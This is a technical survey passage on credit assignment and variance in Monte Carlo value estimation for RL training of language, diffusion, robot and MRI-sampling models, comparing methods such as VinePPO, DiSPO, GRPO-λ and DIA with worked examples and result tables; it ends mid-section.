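Estimating the value of a single step by finishing the output many times predates today's chatbots. *SeqGAN* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) used this method to train a text generator in competition with a discriminator, a second network that estimates the probability that a text came from the real data. Generative adversarial networks for images train the generator by passing the discriminator's gradient back into it, but text consists of discrete tokens, and a gradient cannot pass through the choice of a token. *SeqGAN* therefore treated the generator as a policy and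 the discriminator's score as its reward.

That left them with the familiar difficulty that the discriminator could score only whole sentences. The preprint version, *SeqGAN* (2016), describes the remedy. After each token, a rollout policy writes the rest of the sentence $N$ times, the discriminator scores the $N$ finished sentences, and the average becomes the action value of the token:

$$\hat Q(s_t, a_t) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} D\big(\text{text up to and including } a_t,\ \text{sampled ending } n\big)$$

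At the last token, the sentence is complete, so the discriminator's score is used directly as the reward. As the generator improves, the discriminator is retrained on the new sentences, so the reward for the same sentence changes during training. A fixed check of a final answer does not have this problem.

### VinePPO

Early reinforcement learning for large language models usually used PPO with a critic, a second network that predicts the value of every partial text. PPO combines these predictions with the observed rewards, which is one way to reduce the noise of single returns. The critic takes a lot of compute because it is typically as large as the model itself, and its predictions have to be accurate enough to distinguish between steps.

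Kazemnejad and colleagues tested that assumption in the VinePPO paper. On reasoning tasks, the critics' estimates of the expected return were often poor, and the critics barely beat random choice when comparing alternative steps from the same state. Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible reason in *Segment Policy Optimization*. Each prompt acts like a separate environment, and the critic trains on only a few outputs per prompt, perhaps eight, so what it learns from one problem transfers poorly to the next.

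VinePPO replaces PPO's critic with value estimates from sampled completions. It splits each sampled solution at its line breaks and samples nine completions from the start of each line, using the current model. The share of correct completions estimates the value of that state, and the difference between neighbouring values is the advantage assigned to every token in the line. VinePPO uses the extra completions only to estimate values and updates the parameters on the original solutions.

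Kazemnejad and colleagues compared VinePPO with PPO and other methods on GSM8K and on MATH, a set of competition problems. VinePPO was consistently more accurate than PPO on both, and needed up to 3.0 times less wall-clock time. It also reached a higher test accuracy for a given training accuracy, so it generalised better from the same problems and memorised less.

Guo and colleagues compared their own method with the earlier baseline results. With a model of 1.1 billion parameters on GSM8K, their method reached 56.7%, PPO roughly 50% and GRPO 44.6%, with VinePPO between PPO and their method. When they ran GRPO themselves it scored 45.7%, so the reused GRPO result was not unusually low. The model is small by current standards, and the gap may not be the same size for large ones.

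Much of the work since then has tried to get the same information from fewer completions. Zhang counts 56 methods between January 2024 and July 2026 whose main contribution is a way to assign credit in language-model training.

### What the completions cost

Suppose a model writes a 500-token answer in ten steps of 50 tokens, and the method samples nine completions from the start of each step. If the completions end at the same length as the original, those from the first step run to 500 tokens each, those from the second to 450, and so on down to 50. One completion from each starting point comes to

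$$500 + 450 + \dots + 50 = 2{,}750 \text{ tokens}$$

and nine from each come to 24,750, about 50 times the length of the answer. In general, $K$ completions from the start of each of $m$ equal steps cost $K(m+1)/2$ times the answer. A starting point at every token, as in SeqGAN, would push the example to more than 2,200 times.

When steps have a fixed length, a longer answer has more starting points and longer completions from each, so the number of sampled tokens grows with the square of the answer's length. Zhang cites an average answer length of about 23,000 tokens for the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. An answer of that length has 460 starting points if each step is 50 tokens, and sampling nine completions from each would take nearly 48 million tokens for a single training example. Guo and colleagues left VinePPO out of their long-reasoning comparison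 because they considered it impractical in that setting.

VinePPO can still be faster than PPO, partly because it has no critic to train and its completions only require running the model, in parallel and without computing gradients. Short answers also keep sampling fast, and the speed advantage may well disappear with long ones.

Guo and colleagues reduce the computation in two ways. The first is to choose better starting points. A token that the model was almost certain to write can hardly change the value of the text, so they count only low-probability tokens and cut the answer after every fifth one. They still sample nine completions at each cut. This method beat VinePPO on GSM8K and spent less time on generation because it made fewer cuts. Cutting after every second low-probability token was only slightly better than cutting after every fifth, while cutting after every hundredth was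 much worse.

In a side experiment in the same paper, Guo and colleagues updated the model only on the low-probability tokens. Doing this with plain GRPO, which samples no extra completions, raised accuracy from 45.7% to 53.6%, closing 7.9 of the 11 points between GRPO and their full method. On this task, much of the benefit therefore came from knowing which tokens were real decisions, and these could be identified from the model's own probabilities.

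The second way is to train on the completions as well as use them to estimate value. Guo and colleagues train on every branch of a tree in which the model writes six openings, continues each in six ways and finishes each of those in six ways, for 216 complete answers. The value of a branch is the average reward of the answers that include it, and its advantage is that value minus the average over its siblings.

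In the GSM8K version, the first two layers are 30 tokens each and the last runs to the end of the answer. For a 500-token answer, sharing the first 60 tokens would save only about a tenth of the sampling, so most of the benefit must come from the reuse. The tree also assigns separate credit only within those 60 tokens. The remaining tokens form one long segment and share a single outcome, much as in GRPO.

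On longer reasoning with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, the tree method solved 73.6% of MATH500 when answers were limited to about 2,000 tokens, against 62.0% for GRPO. The scores were 82.8% and 75.2% at 4,000 tokens, and 84.8% and 84.0% at 32,000 tokens, far beyond the length used in training. The gain therefore comes mostly from reaching answers in fewer tokens, as Guo and colleagues also suggest.

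Sampled completions are also uninformative when almost none of them succeed. Yang and colleagues collected competition problems that a 4-billion-parameter model had failed in all 128 attempts, then sampled completions from just before and just after the first wrong step in its solutions. The success rates were 0.0726% and 0.0713%, respectively. Nine completions from each point would nearly always all fail, so both estimates would be zero and would not identify the wrong step.

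Their alternative assigns credit without sampling completions. The model compares its failed solution with a reference solution, marks the first error and writes a replacement for that one step. Completions from the replacement succeeded 1.56% of the time, about 22 times as often. Fine-tuning on these replacements before ordinary reinforcement learning raised accuracy on IMO-AnswerBench, a set of Olympiad-level problems, by nearly 14% over the base model. The method needs a reference solution for every problem, which mathematics datasets often include but many other tasks lack.

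### Masked diffusion models: saved states and quick endings

Completions take less compute in masked diffusion language models because the model proposes a token for every remaining blank in a single pass, so an ending can take far fewer passes than it has tokens. The standard training method, diffu-GRPO, adapts GRPO to these models but does not take advantage of this. It assigns a single credit to the whole filling process based on the finished text.

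Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, reward a stretch of denoising steps by the change in completion success between its start and end. They complete the text several times from each of the two states and subtract the earlier success rate from the later one. If 20% of completions from the earlier state are correct and 60% from the later state, the steps in between receive a reward of +0.4. At $\gamma = 1$, this is the same quantity that VinePPO computes for a line of text.

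Their full definition sums these differences over all pairs of points, which takes too many completions for routine use. The practical version always uses the blank row as the earlier point. GRPO already samples completions from the blank row as its ordinary outputs, so the only new work is to pick one intermediate row at random and complete the text from there. To do this, they append 64 blanks to the text written so far, and the model fills them in.

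They add the result to the credit of an output only if its ordinary GRPO advantage is positive:

$$\hat A_i^{\text{total}} = \hat A_i + \mathbb{1}[\hat A_i > 0]\,\big(\hat V(\text{partly filled row}) - \hat V(\text{blank row})\big)$$

The condition prevents wrong answers from receiving the bonus. Without it, average accuracy was 44.3% instead of 53.3% on Countdown, a puzzle where the goal is to reach a target number by arithmetic on a few given numbers. The reward is computed from intermediate states, but every token in the output receives the same value. The method separates correct answers that were taking shape early from those that appeared at the last moment, but it doesn't identify which step helped.

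Training with values estimated from sampled completions seems to change how the model uses its steps. Xie and colleagues stopped the process after 32 of 64 steps and filled all the remaining blanks at once. On Countdown, 27.3% of these early answers were correct, compared with 6.6% after diffu-GRPO. Estimates from one completion per state were too noisy to help much, but three or more completions worked well. An iteration took 3.42 seconds, compared with 3.19 for diffu-GRPO. Using all pairs of points raised Countdown accuracy by about another 4 percentage points and took 6.23 seconds per iteration.

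DiSPO, from Oba and colleagues, goes further towards crediting single states. While the model generates its ordinary outputs, DiSPO saves the probabilities the model computes for every blank at each step. For a saved step, it then draws $Z = 2$ different fillings of all the blanks from those probabilities, which requires no further denoising. It scores both finished texts, subtracts their average score from each, and updates only the tokens that were blank at that step. Oba and colleagues add this update to the ordinary one from the final reward. They use LLaDA-8B-Instruct throughout.

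The figures below are percentages of correct answers, averaged over answer lengths of 128, 256 and 512 tokens.

| Training | Sudoku (4×4) | Countdown | GSM8K | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0 | 18.7 | 74.5 | 31.5 |
| diffu-GRPO, final reward only | 14.1 | 33.9 | 78.1 | 36.5 |
| with the process reward of Xie and colleagues | 19.6 | 53.3 | 79.2 | 36.8 |
| with the branching of Oba and colleagues | 31.4 | 53.9 | 79.9 | 37.8 |

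Both methods help a great deal on the two puzzles but little on the mathematics. On MATH500, branching gains six or seven problems out of 500. This fits how the puzzles work, since one wrong cell early in a Sudoku ruins the rest. The first violation of a Sudoku rule came later in generation after DiSPO training than after diffu-GRPO, so the model made fewer early choices it could not undo.

DiSPO also improved a stronger starting method, SPG, from 26.2% to 43.5% on Sudoku, but only from 67.2% to 68.5% on Countdown. The small gain on Countdown suggests that some of DiSPO's improvement over diffu-GRPO comes from diffu-GRPO being a weak baseline.

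Filling every blank at once, each independently of the others, is quick but much cruder than the model's normal procedure, and from an early row it nearly always gives a wrong answer. Both branches then score zero, so comparing them provides no information. Among intermediate rows picked uniformly at random, only 17.8% gave branches with different rewards, and the share rose sharply towards the end. Oba and colleagues therefore pick late rows more often. On Sudoku this gave 23.3%, compared with 21.9% for a uniform choice and 19.4% when they favoured early rows. As a result, the method learns least about the early steps, where a wrong choice does the most damage.

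Those three figures come from runs in which the branching update had a weight of 0.1. The Sudoku score was 31.4% with a weight of 0.5, which is the figure in the table, and 27.6% with a weight of 0.9, so the size of the improvement depends heavily on this weight. Three or four branches per row scored about the same as two. Although DiSPO adds no denoising runs, its extra scoring and probability calculations slowed training to about 0.4 times the speed of diffu-GRPO. On Sudoku, it still overtook diffu-GRPO within the same training time.

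## Variance: how noisy the estimates are and what reduces the noise

A Monte Carlo estimate is right on average, but training uses each estimate as it comes, and a single one can be badly off. For a pass/fail reward, one formula gives the size of the error. If the policy finishes an output correctly with probability $p$ from some state, a single completion returns 1 or 0 and has variance $p(1-p)$. The average over $K$ independent completions has variance

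$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat V) = \frac{p(1-p)}{K}$$

The standard deviation, the square root of this variance, is the typical size of the error. It is largest at $p = 0.5$ and close to zero when completions from the state almost always fail or almost always succeed. Halving the standard deviation takes four times as many completions.

The example of steps A and B shows how often such errors reverse a ranking. A earns 0.5 immediately and a later reward of 1 with probability 0.2, while B earns 0.2 immediately and the later reward with probability 0.8. At $\gamma = 1$, B is worth 1.0 and A is worth 0.7. With one rollout for each step, A looks better if its later reward arrives (probability 0.2) or if neither later reward arrives ($0.8 \times 0.2 = 0.16$). A single rollout per step therefore ranks the worse step first 36% of the time.

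With four rollouts each, every later reward adds 0.25 to an average. B starts 0.3 behind, so it needs at least two more successes than A. Call each success of A and each failure of B an upset. Each of the eight rollouts is an upset with probability 0.2, and B's lead in successes is four minus the number of upsets, so A looks better when there are three or more:

$$1 - 0.8^8 - 8(0.2)(0.8)^7 - 28(0.2)^2(0.8)^6 = 1 - 0.1678 - 0.3355 - 0.2936 = 0.203$$

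| Rollouts per step | Standard deviation of each average | Chance that A looks better |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 36% |
| 4 | 0.20 | 20% |
| 9 | 0.13 | 5% |
| 16 | 0.10 | 2% |

The decline is not smooth. Three rollouts give the wrong order 10% of the time, less often than four, because with three, each success adds 0.33 to the estimate, so a lead of one success is enough.

A and B are also unusually easy to tell apart. If a step raises the chance of success from 50% to 55%, the states before and after it each need about 800 completions for that gap to equal two standard deviations of the difference between their averages. With nine completions per state, as in VinePPO, the credit for a step that leaves the chance of success at 50% has a standard deviation of 0.24 around zero. Much of the credit within any one solution is therefore noise, which cancels only over many solutions.

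### Why longer outputs are noisier

Write $z_t = \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the push that makes step $t$ more likely. With a terminal reward and a baseline $b$, one output gives the gradient estimate $(R - b)\sum_t z_t$. In every state the push averages to zero, whatever happened earlier, so the pushes of different steps are uncorrelated and their variances add up. If the reward depends only weakly on any single step, then for each parameter

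$$\operatorname{Var} \approx T \, v \; \mathbb{E}\big[(R-b)^2\big]$$

where $v$ is the average variance of one push. The noise grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the useful part of the gradient need not. If one line decides whether a proof works, its contribution is the same in a short proof and a long one, and the long proof needs more samples to reveal it.

By this formula, going from a 500-token answer to a 23,000-token one multiplies the variance by 46. Agents that use tools over many turns produce even longer records. Zhang cites a setup on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. The variance grows by less than the token count suggests, because some of those tokens come from the tools and the model doesn't choose them.

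Crediting each step with its own advantage would remove the factor $T$. With a terminal reward and $\gamma = 1$, the advantages of all the steps add up to $R - V(s_1)$, because the values in between cancel. Each advantage also averages to zero given what came before, so their variances add up too:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}\big[A(s_t,a_t)^2\big] = \operatorname{Var}(R) \quad \text{for a given prompt}$$

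If each push is multiplied by its own exact advantage, the noise is roughly $v \operatorname{Var}(R)$, regardless of output length. Estimated advantages reduce the noise less. An advantage estimated from $K$ completions per state has an error variance of up to about $2p(1-p)/K$, where $p$ is the success rate from the prompt, and every token in the line shares that error. With nine completions, the error alone can produce 2/9 as much noise as uniform credit.

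### Reusing old samples

Sampling takes most of the effort, so it is tempting to train on outputs from an earlier version of the policy. The standard correction, importance sampling, weights each old output by how much more or less likely the new policy is to produce it. That weight is a product over all the steps:

$$w(\tau) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

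*Truncating Trajectories in Monte Carlo Reinforcement Learning* (Poiani, Metelli and Restelli, 2023) uses an error bound proportional to $\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[w^2]/K}$ for $K$ reweighted samples, where $w$ is a sample's weight. The average weight is always 1, but its second moment $\mathbb{E}[w^2]$ multiplies from step to step. If the old policy picked each of two tokens half the time and the new one picks them 55% and 45% of the time, the second moment for that step is $(0.55^2 + 0.45^2)/0.5 = 1.01$. Over 1,000 such steps the product is $1.01^{1000} \approx 21{,}000$, so 21,000 old outputs give about the precision of one fresh output.

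PPO and GRPO avoid the product of probability ratios across tokens by using each token's own ratio and clipping it. This ignores how the probabilities of earlier tokens have changed, which is acceptable only while the policy stays close to the one that generated the samples.

Physicists who simulate rare events face the same waste. In *A reinforcement learning approach to rare trajectory sampling*, Rose, Mair and Garrahan (2020) study random walks that must end at their starting point without going below it. The probability of such a walk falls as $T^{-3/2}$ with the number of steps $T$, and at 1,000 steps only about one walk in 20,000 meets both conditions. The researchers train a new sampler to produce these rare walks directly instead of reweighting ordinary ones.

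### More rollouts and better baselines

Using n times as many rollouts divides the variance of the estimate by n, but it also takes n times as much sampling. Adding rollouts is therefore the most dependable way to reduce the noise, though often the most compute-intensive.

A baseline can reduce variance with almost no extra computation. For a pass/fail reward with success rate $p$, the noise term $\mathbb{E}[(R-b)^2]$ equals $p$ without a baseline and $p(1-p)$ when the baseline is $p$, so the baseline multiplies the variance by $1-p$. The variance falls by 90% if the model solves a problem 90% of the time, but by only 10% if it solves the problem 10% of the time. GRPO's group average provides this baseline, using outputs that the method has to sample anyway.

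The value of the current state is a better baseline, because the remaining uncertainty $V(s_t)(1 - V(s_t))$ usually shrinks as more of the answer is generated. Using it requires estimating the value of every state, with extra rollouts or a critic.

### Shorter rollouts for some samples

Discounted rewards offer another saving, because late rewards count for less and need less precise estimates. Monte Carlo training normally spends its budget on runs of equal length. Poiani and colleagues let the lengths differ and average the reward at each step over the $n_t$ runs that reach it. The estimate of the return remains unbiased as long as at least one run goes to the end. Their bound on its error holds with probability at least $1-\delta$, for rewards between 0 and 1:

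$$|\text{error}| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\log\tfrac{2}{\delta}\,\sum_{t=1}^{T}\frac{c_t}{n_t}}, \qquad c_t = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\big(\gamma^{t-1}+\gamma^{t}-2\gamma^{T}\big)}{1-\gamma}$$

Since $c_t$ falls over time, early steps should get more samples. With a large enough budget, making $n_t$ proportional to $\sqrt{c_t}$ gives a bound at most $\sqrt 2$ times as wide as the best possible schedule's. At $\gamma = 0.95$ and 100 steps, equal-length runs need about 2.6 times as many sampled steps as this formula to give the same bound.

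Poiani and colleagues added the schedule to an existing training method and tested it on a simulated reservoir, a robot arm and a supply chain. On average over five runs, the modified method beat the original on all three, and the margin was larger at $\gamma = 0.95$ than at 0.999.

Most generators cannot use truncation because their reward comes only at the end, and a run that stops early never reaches it. Poiani and colleagues accept that equal-length runs are preferable in that case. Even with a reward at every step, their formula saves only about a ninth of the budget as $\gamma$ approaches 1, so truncation also needs substantial discounting.

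When rewards are terminal, it makes more sense to vary the number of completions than their length. A state with a 50% chance of success has more than twice the standard deviation of one with a 95% chance, so it should get more than twice as many completions. Nobody knows these chances in advance, so an adaptive method has to use some completions to estimate them.

### Bootstrapping

A critic's prediction can replace the later part of a sampled return. This is called bootstrapping. After $n$ sampled rewards, the critic $\hat V$ supplies the rest:

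$$G_t^{(n)} = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n \hat V(s_{t+n})$$

A small $n$ leaves little sampling noise but relies heavily on the critic. The $\lambda$-return avoids a single choice of $n$ by averaging over all of them, with weights that a number $\lambda$ between 0 and 1 controls:

$$G_t^{\lambda} = (1-\lambda)\sum_{n=1}^{T-t}\lambda^{n-1} G_t^{(n)} + \lambda^{T-t} G_t$$

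At $\lambda = 0$ only the next reward and the critic's prediction count, and at $\lambda = 1$ the result is the ordinary Monte Carlo return. Subtracting $\hat V(s_t)$ gives an equivalent formula for the advantage, which PPO uses under the name generalized advantage estimation:

$$\hat A_t = \sum_{l=0}^{T-t} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \delta_{t+l}, \qquad \delta_t = r_t + \gamma \hat V(s_{t+1}) - \hat V(s_t)$$

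The error $\delta_t$ is the critic's surprise at one step: the reward plus the new prediction, minus the old prediction.

The three-sentence answer shows that lowering $\lambda$ reduces noise but can add bias from the critic. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a rollout through opening B returns either 1.28 or 0.47, and the lower return is below opening A's 0.59. With an exact critic and $\lambda = 0.5$, the same rollouts give 1.04 and 0.83, so B ranks first either way. Now suppose the critic assigns the third sentence a 10% chance of success when the true chance is 60%. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate for B is always 0.551, below A's 0.59, no matter how many rollouts are averaged. At $\lambda = 0.5$, the average estimate is 0.65, which is still too low but above A's.

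With a terminal reward and $\gamma = 1$, the credit for a step $l$ steps before the end includes the final reward with weight $\lambda^l$. At $\lambda = 0.95$, that weight is below 0.01 for steps 100 or more from the end, so the critic determines nearly all the credit for the early part of a long answer. The VinePPO experiments found that critics for language models have been poor at estimating this credit.

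### GRPO-λ: traces without a critic

Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues (2025), in *GRPO-λ*, tried to bring the $\lambda$ formula to GRPO, which has no critic. They start from an identity that changes the order of summation:

$$\sum_{t} \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \sum_{l \ge 0} (\gamma\lambda)^l \delta_{t+l} \;=\; \sum_t \delta_t \sum_{l=0}^{t-1} (\gamma\lambda)^l\, \nabla \log \pi_\theta(a_{t-l} \mid s_{t-l})$$

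On the right, each surprise adjusts the token where it occurred and the tokens before it, with less effect on tokens further back. The inner sum is called an eligibility trace.

Without a critic there is no $\delta_t$, so Parthasarathi and colleagues put GRPO's group advantage in its place. The substitution changes what the method does. Because that advantage is the same for every token, the trace only adds a weight that depends on position. Before clipping, token $t$ receives a total weight of

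$$\sum_{l=0}^{T-t}\lambda^l = \frac{1-\lambda^{T-t+1}}{1-\lambda}$$

In a 256-token answer with $\lambda = 0.99$, the first token has a weight of 92 and the last a weight of 1, but a decisive token and a useless one at the same position still get equal credit. $\lambda$ also doesn't set the balance between sampling and a critic here, since $\lambda = 0$ reduces to plain GRPO, which relies on sampled rewards alone. The paper is inconsistent about how $\lambda$ affects variance. Its main text links $\lambda = 1$ to high variance, while in its appendix variance falls as $\lambda$ rises.

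Parthasarathi and colleagues trained four models on mathematics problems and tested them on five benchmarks. The scores below are percentages of correct answers, averaged across the benchmarks and training sets.

| Model | GRPO | GRPO-λ |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math, 1.5 billion parameters | 33.4 | 34.6 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 33.5 | 36.3 |
| R1-Distill-LLaMA, 3 billion | 14.2 | 20.0 |
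| R1-Distill-Qwen, 7 billion | 42.9 | 45.1 |

The gain averages 3 points, and training took about as long as with GRPO. Better credit assignment is probably not the main reason for the gain. Parthasarathi and colleagues also tested a simpler variant that multiplies each token's loss by the accumulated trace. This variant favours late tokens, while the main version favours early ones, yet the two performed about equally well.

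GRPO-λ also raises every advantage below −0.1 to −0.1, which softens the penalty for wrong answers. The paper lists this among the settings specific to GRPO-λ, so its comparison with GRPO changes two things at once.

The method is also less stable. It moved the models further from their starting point than GRPO did, and raising the negative advantages made the drift orders of magnitude larger. This may be partly because the trace puts a decayed product of many tokens' probability ratios back into the update. The small models trained on answers of at most 256 tokens and the largest on at most 768, so the experiments don't cover the lengths at which uniform credit is noisiest.

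### DIA: a critic inside the denoising chain

A critic has worked better for diffusion models that control robots. Such a model denoises random noise into a short sequence of movements, the robot carries them out, and the cycle repeats. DPPO, an earlier training method, gives every denoising step behind a sequence the same advantage, scaled by a fixed weight that depends on the step's position.

Sohal, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *DIA*, train a critic on the half-denoised movements. Let $\hat V_k$ be its prediction after $k$ denoising steps. The credit for a denoising step is the change in the prediction, plus later changes with fading weight:

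$$\hat A_k^{\text{inner}} = \sum_{l \ge 0} \lambda^l \big(\hat V_{k+l} - \hat V_{k+l-1}\big), \qquad \hat A_k = \hat A^{\text{outer}} + 0.5\, c\, \hat A_k^{\text{inner}}$$

The outer advantage is the usual advantage for the finished movements. The sum runs to the last denoising step, $\lambda$ is 0.95, and $c$ rescales the inner credit to have the same spread as the outer advantage.

The choice of training target for this critic is itself a way to reduce variance. The obvious target is the return that the robot went on to collect. Its variance, given the half-denoised movements, has two parts:

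$$\operatorname{Var}(G) = \underbrace{\operatorname{Var}\big(Q(s,a)\big)}_{\text{which movements result}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[\operatorname{Var}(G \mid s,a)\big]}_{\text{what happens afterwards}}$$

Sohal and colleagues use an estimate of $Q(s,a)$, the action value of the finished movements, as the target. This removes the second part of the variance and keeps the average the same if the estimate is accurate, but any error in the estimate becomes bias.

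They tested the design choices on Transport, a simulated two-armed task, and report training rewards averaged over five runs.

| Method | Training reward |
|---|---|
| Denoising steps and robot moves as one long chain | 235 |
| DPPO with random noise as the inner credit | 299 |
| DPPO | 318 |
| Inner critic trained on observed returns | 332 |
| DIA | 375 |

The low-variance target accounts for most of the gain over DPPO. The random-noise run shows that not every extra perturbation helps. The single long chain performs worst, partly because the critic must predict the effect of a half-denoised movement despite the fresh noise added in every later cycle.

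The critic's predictions also depend on what the denoising has already determined. In an obstacle-avoidance task, Sohal and colleagues started 400 denoising runs from the same noise and split them by whether the robot ended up heading more to the left or to the right. The difference between the two groups' predicted values grew steadily from zero at the start to 0.99 by the last step.

In the final evaluation on Transport, DIA's return was 438.5 and DPPO's was 356.1. Their success rates were 91% and 90%, so the higher return came mainly from the robot finishing sooner. On a lamp-assembly task, success rose from 35% to 47%. When no demonstration of a kitchen task showed the full sequence, DIA completed the task 69% of the time and DPPO never did. When every demonstration showed the full sequence, the two methods tied. DIA took 2–5% more time per training iteration.

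All the tests took place in simulation, and the critic's inputs were small. On Transport, a half-denoised sequence has 112 numbers, while an image model works with many thousands, so these results don't establish that a critic would be accurate enough on half-denoised images.

### The MRI comparison

If long-horizon returns are this noisy, a greedy rule with less noisy estimates might do better even when it optimises the wrong quantity. *Experimental design for MRI by greedy policy search* (Bakker, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) compares the two approaches directly, which is rare. An MRI scanner records an image's frequencies column by column, and skipping columns makes the scan faster. A fixed network reconstructs the image from the columns measured so far, and a policy uses the reconstruction to pick the next column.

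The reward is the stepwise gain in SSIM, a measure of similarity to the true image with a maximum of 1. Training at $\gamma = 1$ therefore optimises the final image, and $\gamma = 0$ is the greedy rule. Bakker and colleagues trained with $\gamma = 0$, $0.9$ and $1$ on scans with 16 or 28 columns left to choose.

| Final SSIM | Knee, 16 steps | Knee, 28 steps | Brain, 16 steps | Brain, 28 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
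| Random columns | 0.6948 | 0.6602 | 0.9020 | 0.5820 |
| Best fixed order | 0.7213 | 0.7421 | 0.9099 | 0.8909 |
| γ = 1 | 0.7223 | 0.7421 | 0.9103 | 0.8886 |
| γ = 0 (greedy) | 0.7230 | 0.7442 | 0.9106 | 0.8917 |
| γ = 0.9 | 0.7232 | 0.7449 | 0.9106 | 0.8921 |

The fixed order adds whichever column helps most on average over the test images, information that is unavailable in a real scan. Greedy training beat full-return training on all four tasks, but by at most 0.003.

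Bakker and colleagues suspected gradient noise and measured the ratio of the average gradient to its standard error. At the end of training, the ratio on the 16-step knee task was 2.51 for the greedy rule and 1.02 for $\gamma = 1$. On the 16-step brain task, it was 7.02 for the greedy rule and 1.45 for $\gamma = 1$. The $\gamma = 1$ policies also varied their choices less between images, as expected if the noise obscured everything except what works on average.

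Noise is only part of the explanation, as Bakker and colleagues say. Training with $\gamma = 0.9$ ended with a noisier gradient than greedy training on all four tasks, but scored as well or slightly better. Greedy and non-greedy training also used different baselines. Greedy training tries eight columns from the same state at every step and compares their gains. Doing that with full returns would multiply the runs eightfold at each step, so the non-greedy methods branch only at the first step. After that, the eight runs are in different states, so their average is a less precise baseline for each one. Some of the noise therefore comes from the baseline rather than the longer horizon.

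Even the small gaps may disappear when the setup changes. In *Learning to sample in Cartesian MRI*, Sanchez (2022) re-tested the greedy policy against a simple fixed order learned from training images. He left out the full-return version because $\gamma = 0.9$ had scored so close to greedy and needed much more computation. With the images cropped much as in the original study, the greedy policy scored 0.6298 and the fixed order 0.6294. With a wider view and columns taken in the other direction, the greedy policy scored 0.7761 and the fixed order 0.7768. Switching to a better reconstruction network raised both policies' scores by 0.01 or more, far more than the gap between them.

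Sanchez also re-tested another group's learned policy, which was meant to plan ahead. The policy had taken more than 20 days to train, while the fixed order took 30 minutes on five processors, but they reached almost the same final SSIM, 0.6882 and 0.6886. The policy used $\gamma = 0.5$, which weights a gain ten steps ahead at about a thousandth of an immediate one, so its result is weak evidence about planning over a whole scan.

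## Bias: whose value is estimated, and what discounting changes

Taking more rollouts brings an estimate closer to its own long-run average, which helps only if that average is the quantity one wants. The guarantee behind Monte Carlo estimates is narrow:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\hat V(s)\big] = V^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s)$$

The Monte Carlo estimate is unbiased when the policy $\pi$ makes every choice after state $s$, each rollout runs to the end, and the rollouts use the same reward and $\gamma$ as the value being estimated. Sampling completions at a lower temperature, capping their length or swapping in a different answer checker gives an unbiased estimate of a different value. If the reward model overrates some answers, the estimate includes that error in full. Zhang proves that running two alternative steps from the same restored state and averaging the difference in reward gives an unbiased estimate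 of credit, but only for that pair of alternatives, continuation policy, horizon and checker.

The policy that generated the rollouts can be poor. *VPFlow* (Hu and Xu, 2026) trains an agent to reach goals using only stored recordings of earlier behaviour, without assuming that this behaviour was good. With a reward of 1 on arrival, the return of a state $d$ steps before the goal is $\gamma^d$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, a recording in which the agent wanders for 40 steps before reaching the goal gives the starting state a return of 0.67, although a direct ten-step route would give 0.90. The method also trains only on goals that a recording reached, so its values don't account for the risk of missing the goal.

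### Steps that pay only if later steps change too

The value under the current policy can be far below the value under the best continuation, so a good step can look like a mistake. DeWeese and Qu (2026), in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes*, analyse an example with two states, left and right. At every step the agent chooses "left" or "right" and ends up in that state. The penalty is 2 for switching states, 1 for staying left and 0 for staying right. The process never ends, and $\gamma = 0.8$. The agent can't tell which state it is in, so its policy is a single number $\theta$, the probability of choosing "right".

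Always choosing "right" is best. Suppose, however, that the agent currently always chooses "left". From the left state this costs $1/(1-0.8) = 5$ in total, and from the right state it costs $2 + 0.8 \times 5 = 6$. Trying "right" once from the left state costs $2 + 0.8 \times 6 = 6.8$, because the old policy takes over and immediately pays to switch back. The estimate is correct, and it counts against the first half of the best plan. The plan becomes cheaper than staying left only if the agent keeps to it for at least four steps:

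| Steps of "right" before going back to "always left" | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | For ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost from the left state | 5 | 6.8 | 5.84 | 5.07 | 4.46 | 2 |

Ordinary policy gradients get stuck here for the same reason. If $\theta$ rises from 0 to 0.01, a single "right" has probability 0.01, but two in a row have probability 0.0001. As the change in $\theta$ approaches zero, only single deviations affect the gradient, and a single deviation lowers the return.

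DeWeese and Qu's remedy is to draw a whole rule, "always left" or "always right", and keep to it for $k$ steps before drawing again. In the example, the trap at $\theta = 0$ disappears at $k = 3$. Three steps are enough, although the table still has them slightly above 5, because the agent starts on the right 40% of the time and saves money there by staying. They also prove that wherever the method settles, its average cost exceeds that of the best fixed rule by at most

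$$\frac{8\,\gamma^k}{1-\gamma}\, g_{\max}$$

where $g_{\max}$ is the largest cost of one step. The guarantee is loose. In the example, "always left" costs 4.2 more than "always right" on average, and the bound doesn't fall below 4.2 until $k = 14$.

The trap depends on the agent using the same probability in both states. If it could choose separately in each, one-step credit would first teach it to stay right when it is already there (4.8 against 6), and moving right from the left state would then cost only 2. A language model is closer to an agent that chooses separately, because it conditions on its whole text, but it still has to visit the new state often enough to learn what to do there. A model that always proves things by splitting into cases will finish a proof by induction badly, so training on accurate estimates will keep discouraging the induction opening. DeWeese and Qu tested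 their method only on small decision problems, and testing a rule for $k$ steps takes more computation as $k$ grows.

Rollouts from an unimproved model can, with a different average, estimate the value of a better policy. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function*, train image models to earn reward while paying a penalty, of strength $\alpha$, for departing from the base model. The value of a state under the best policy, net of that penalty, is

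$$V(s) = \alpha \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{base}}\big[\exp(R/\alpha)\big]$$

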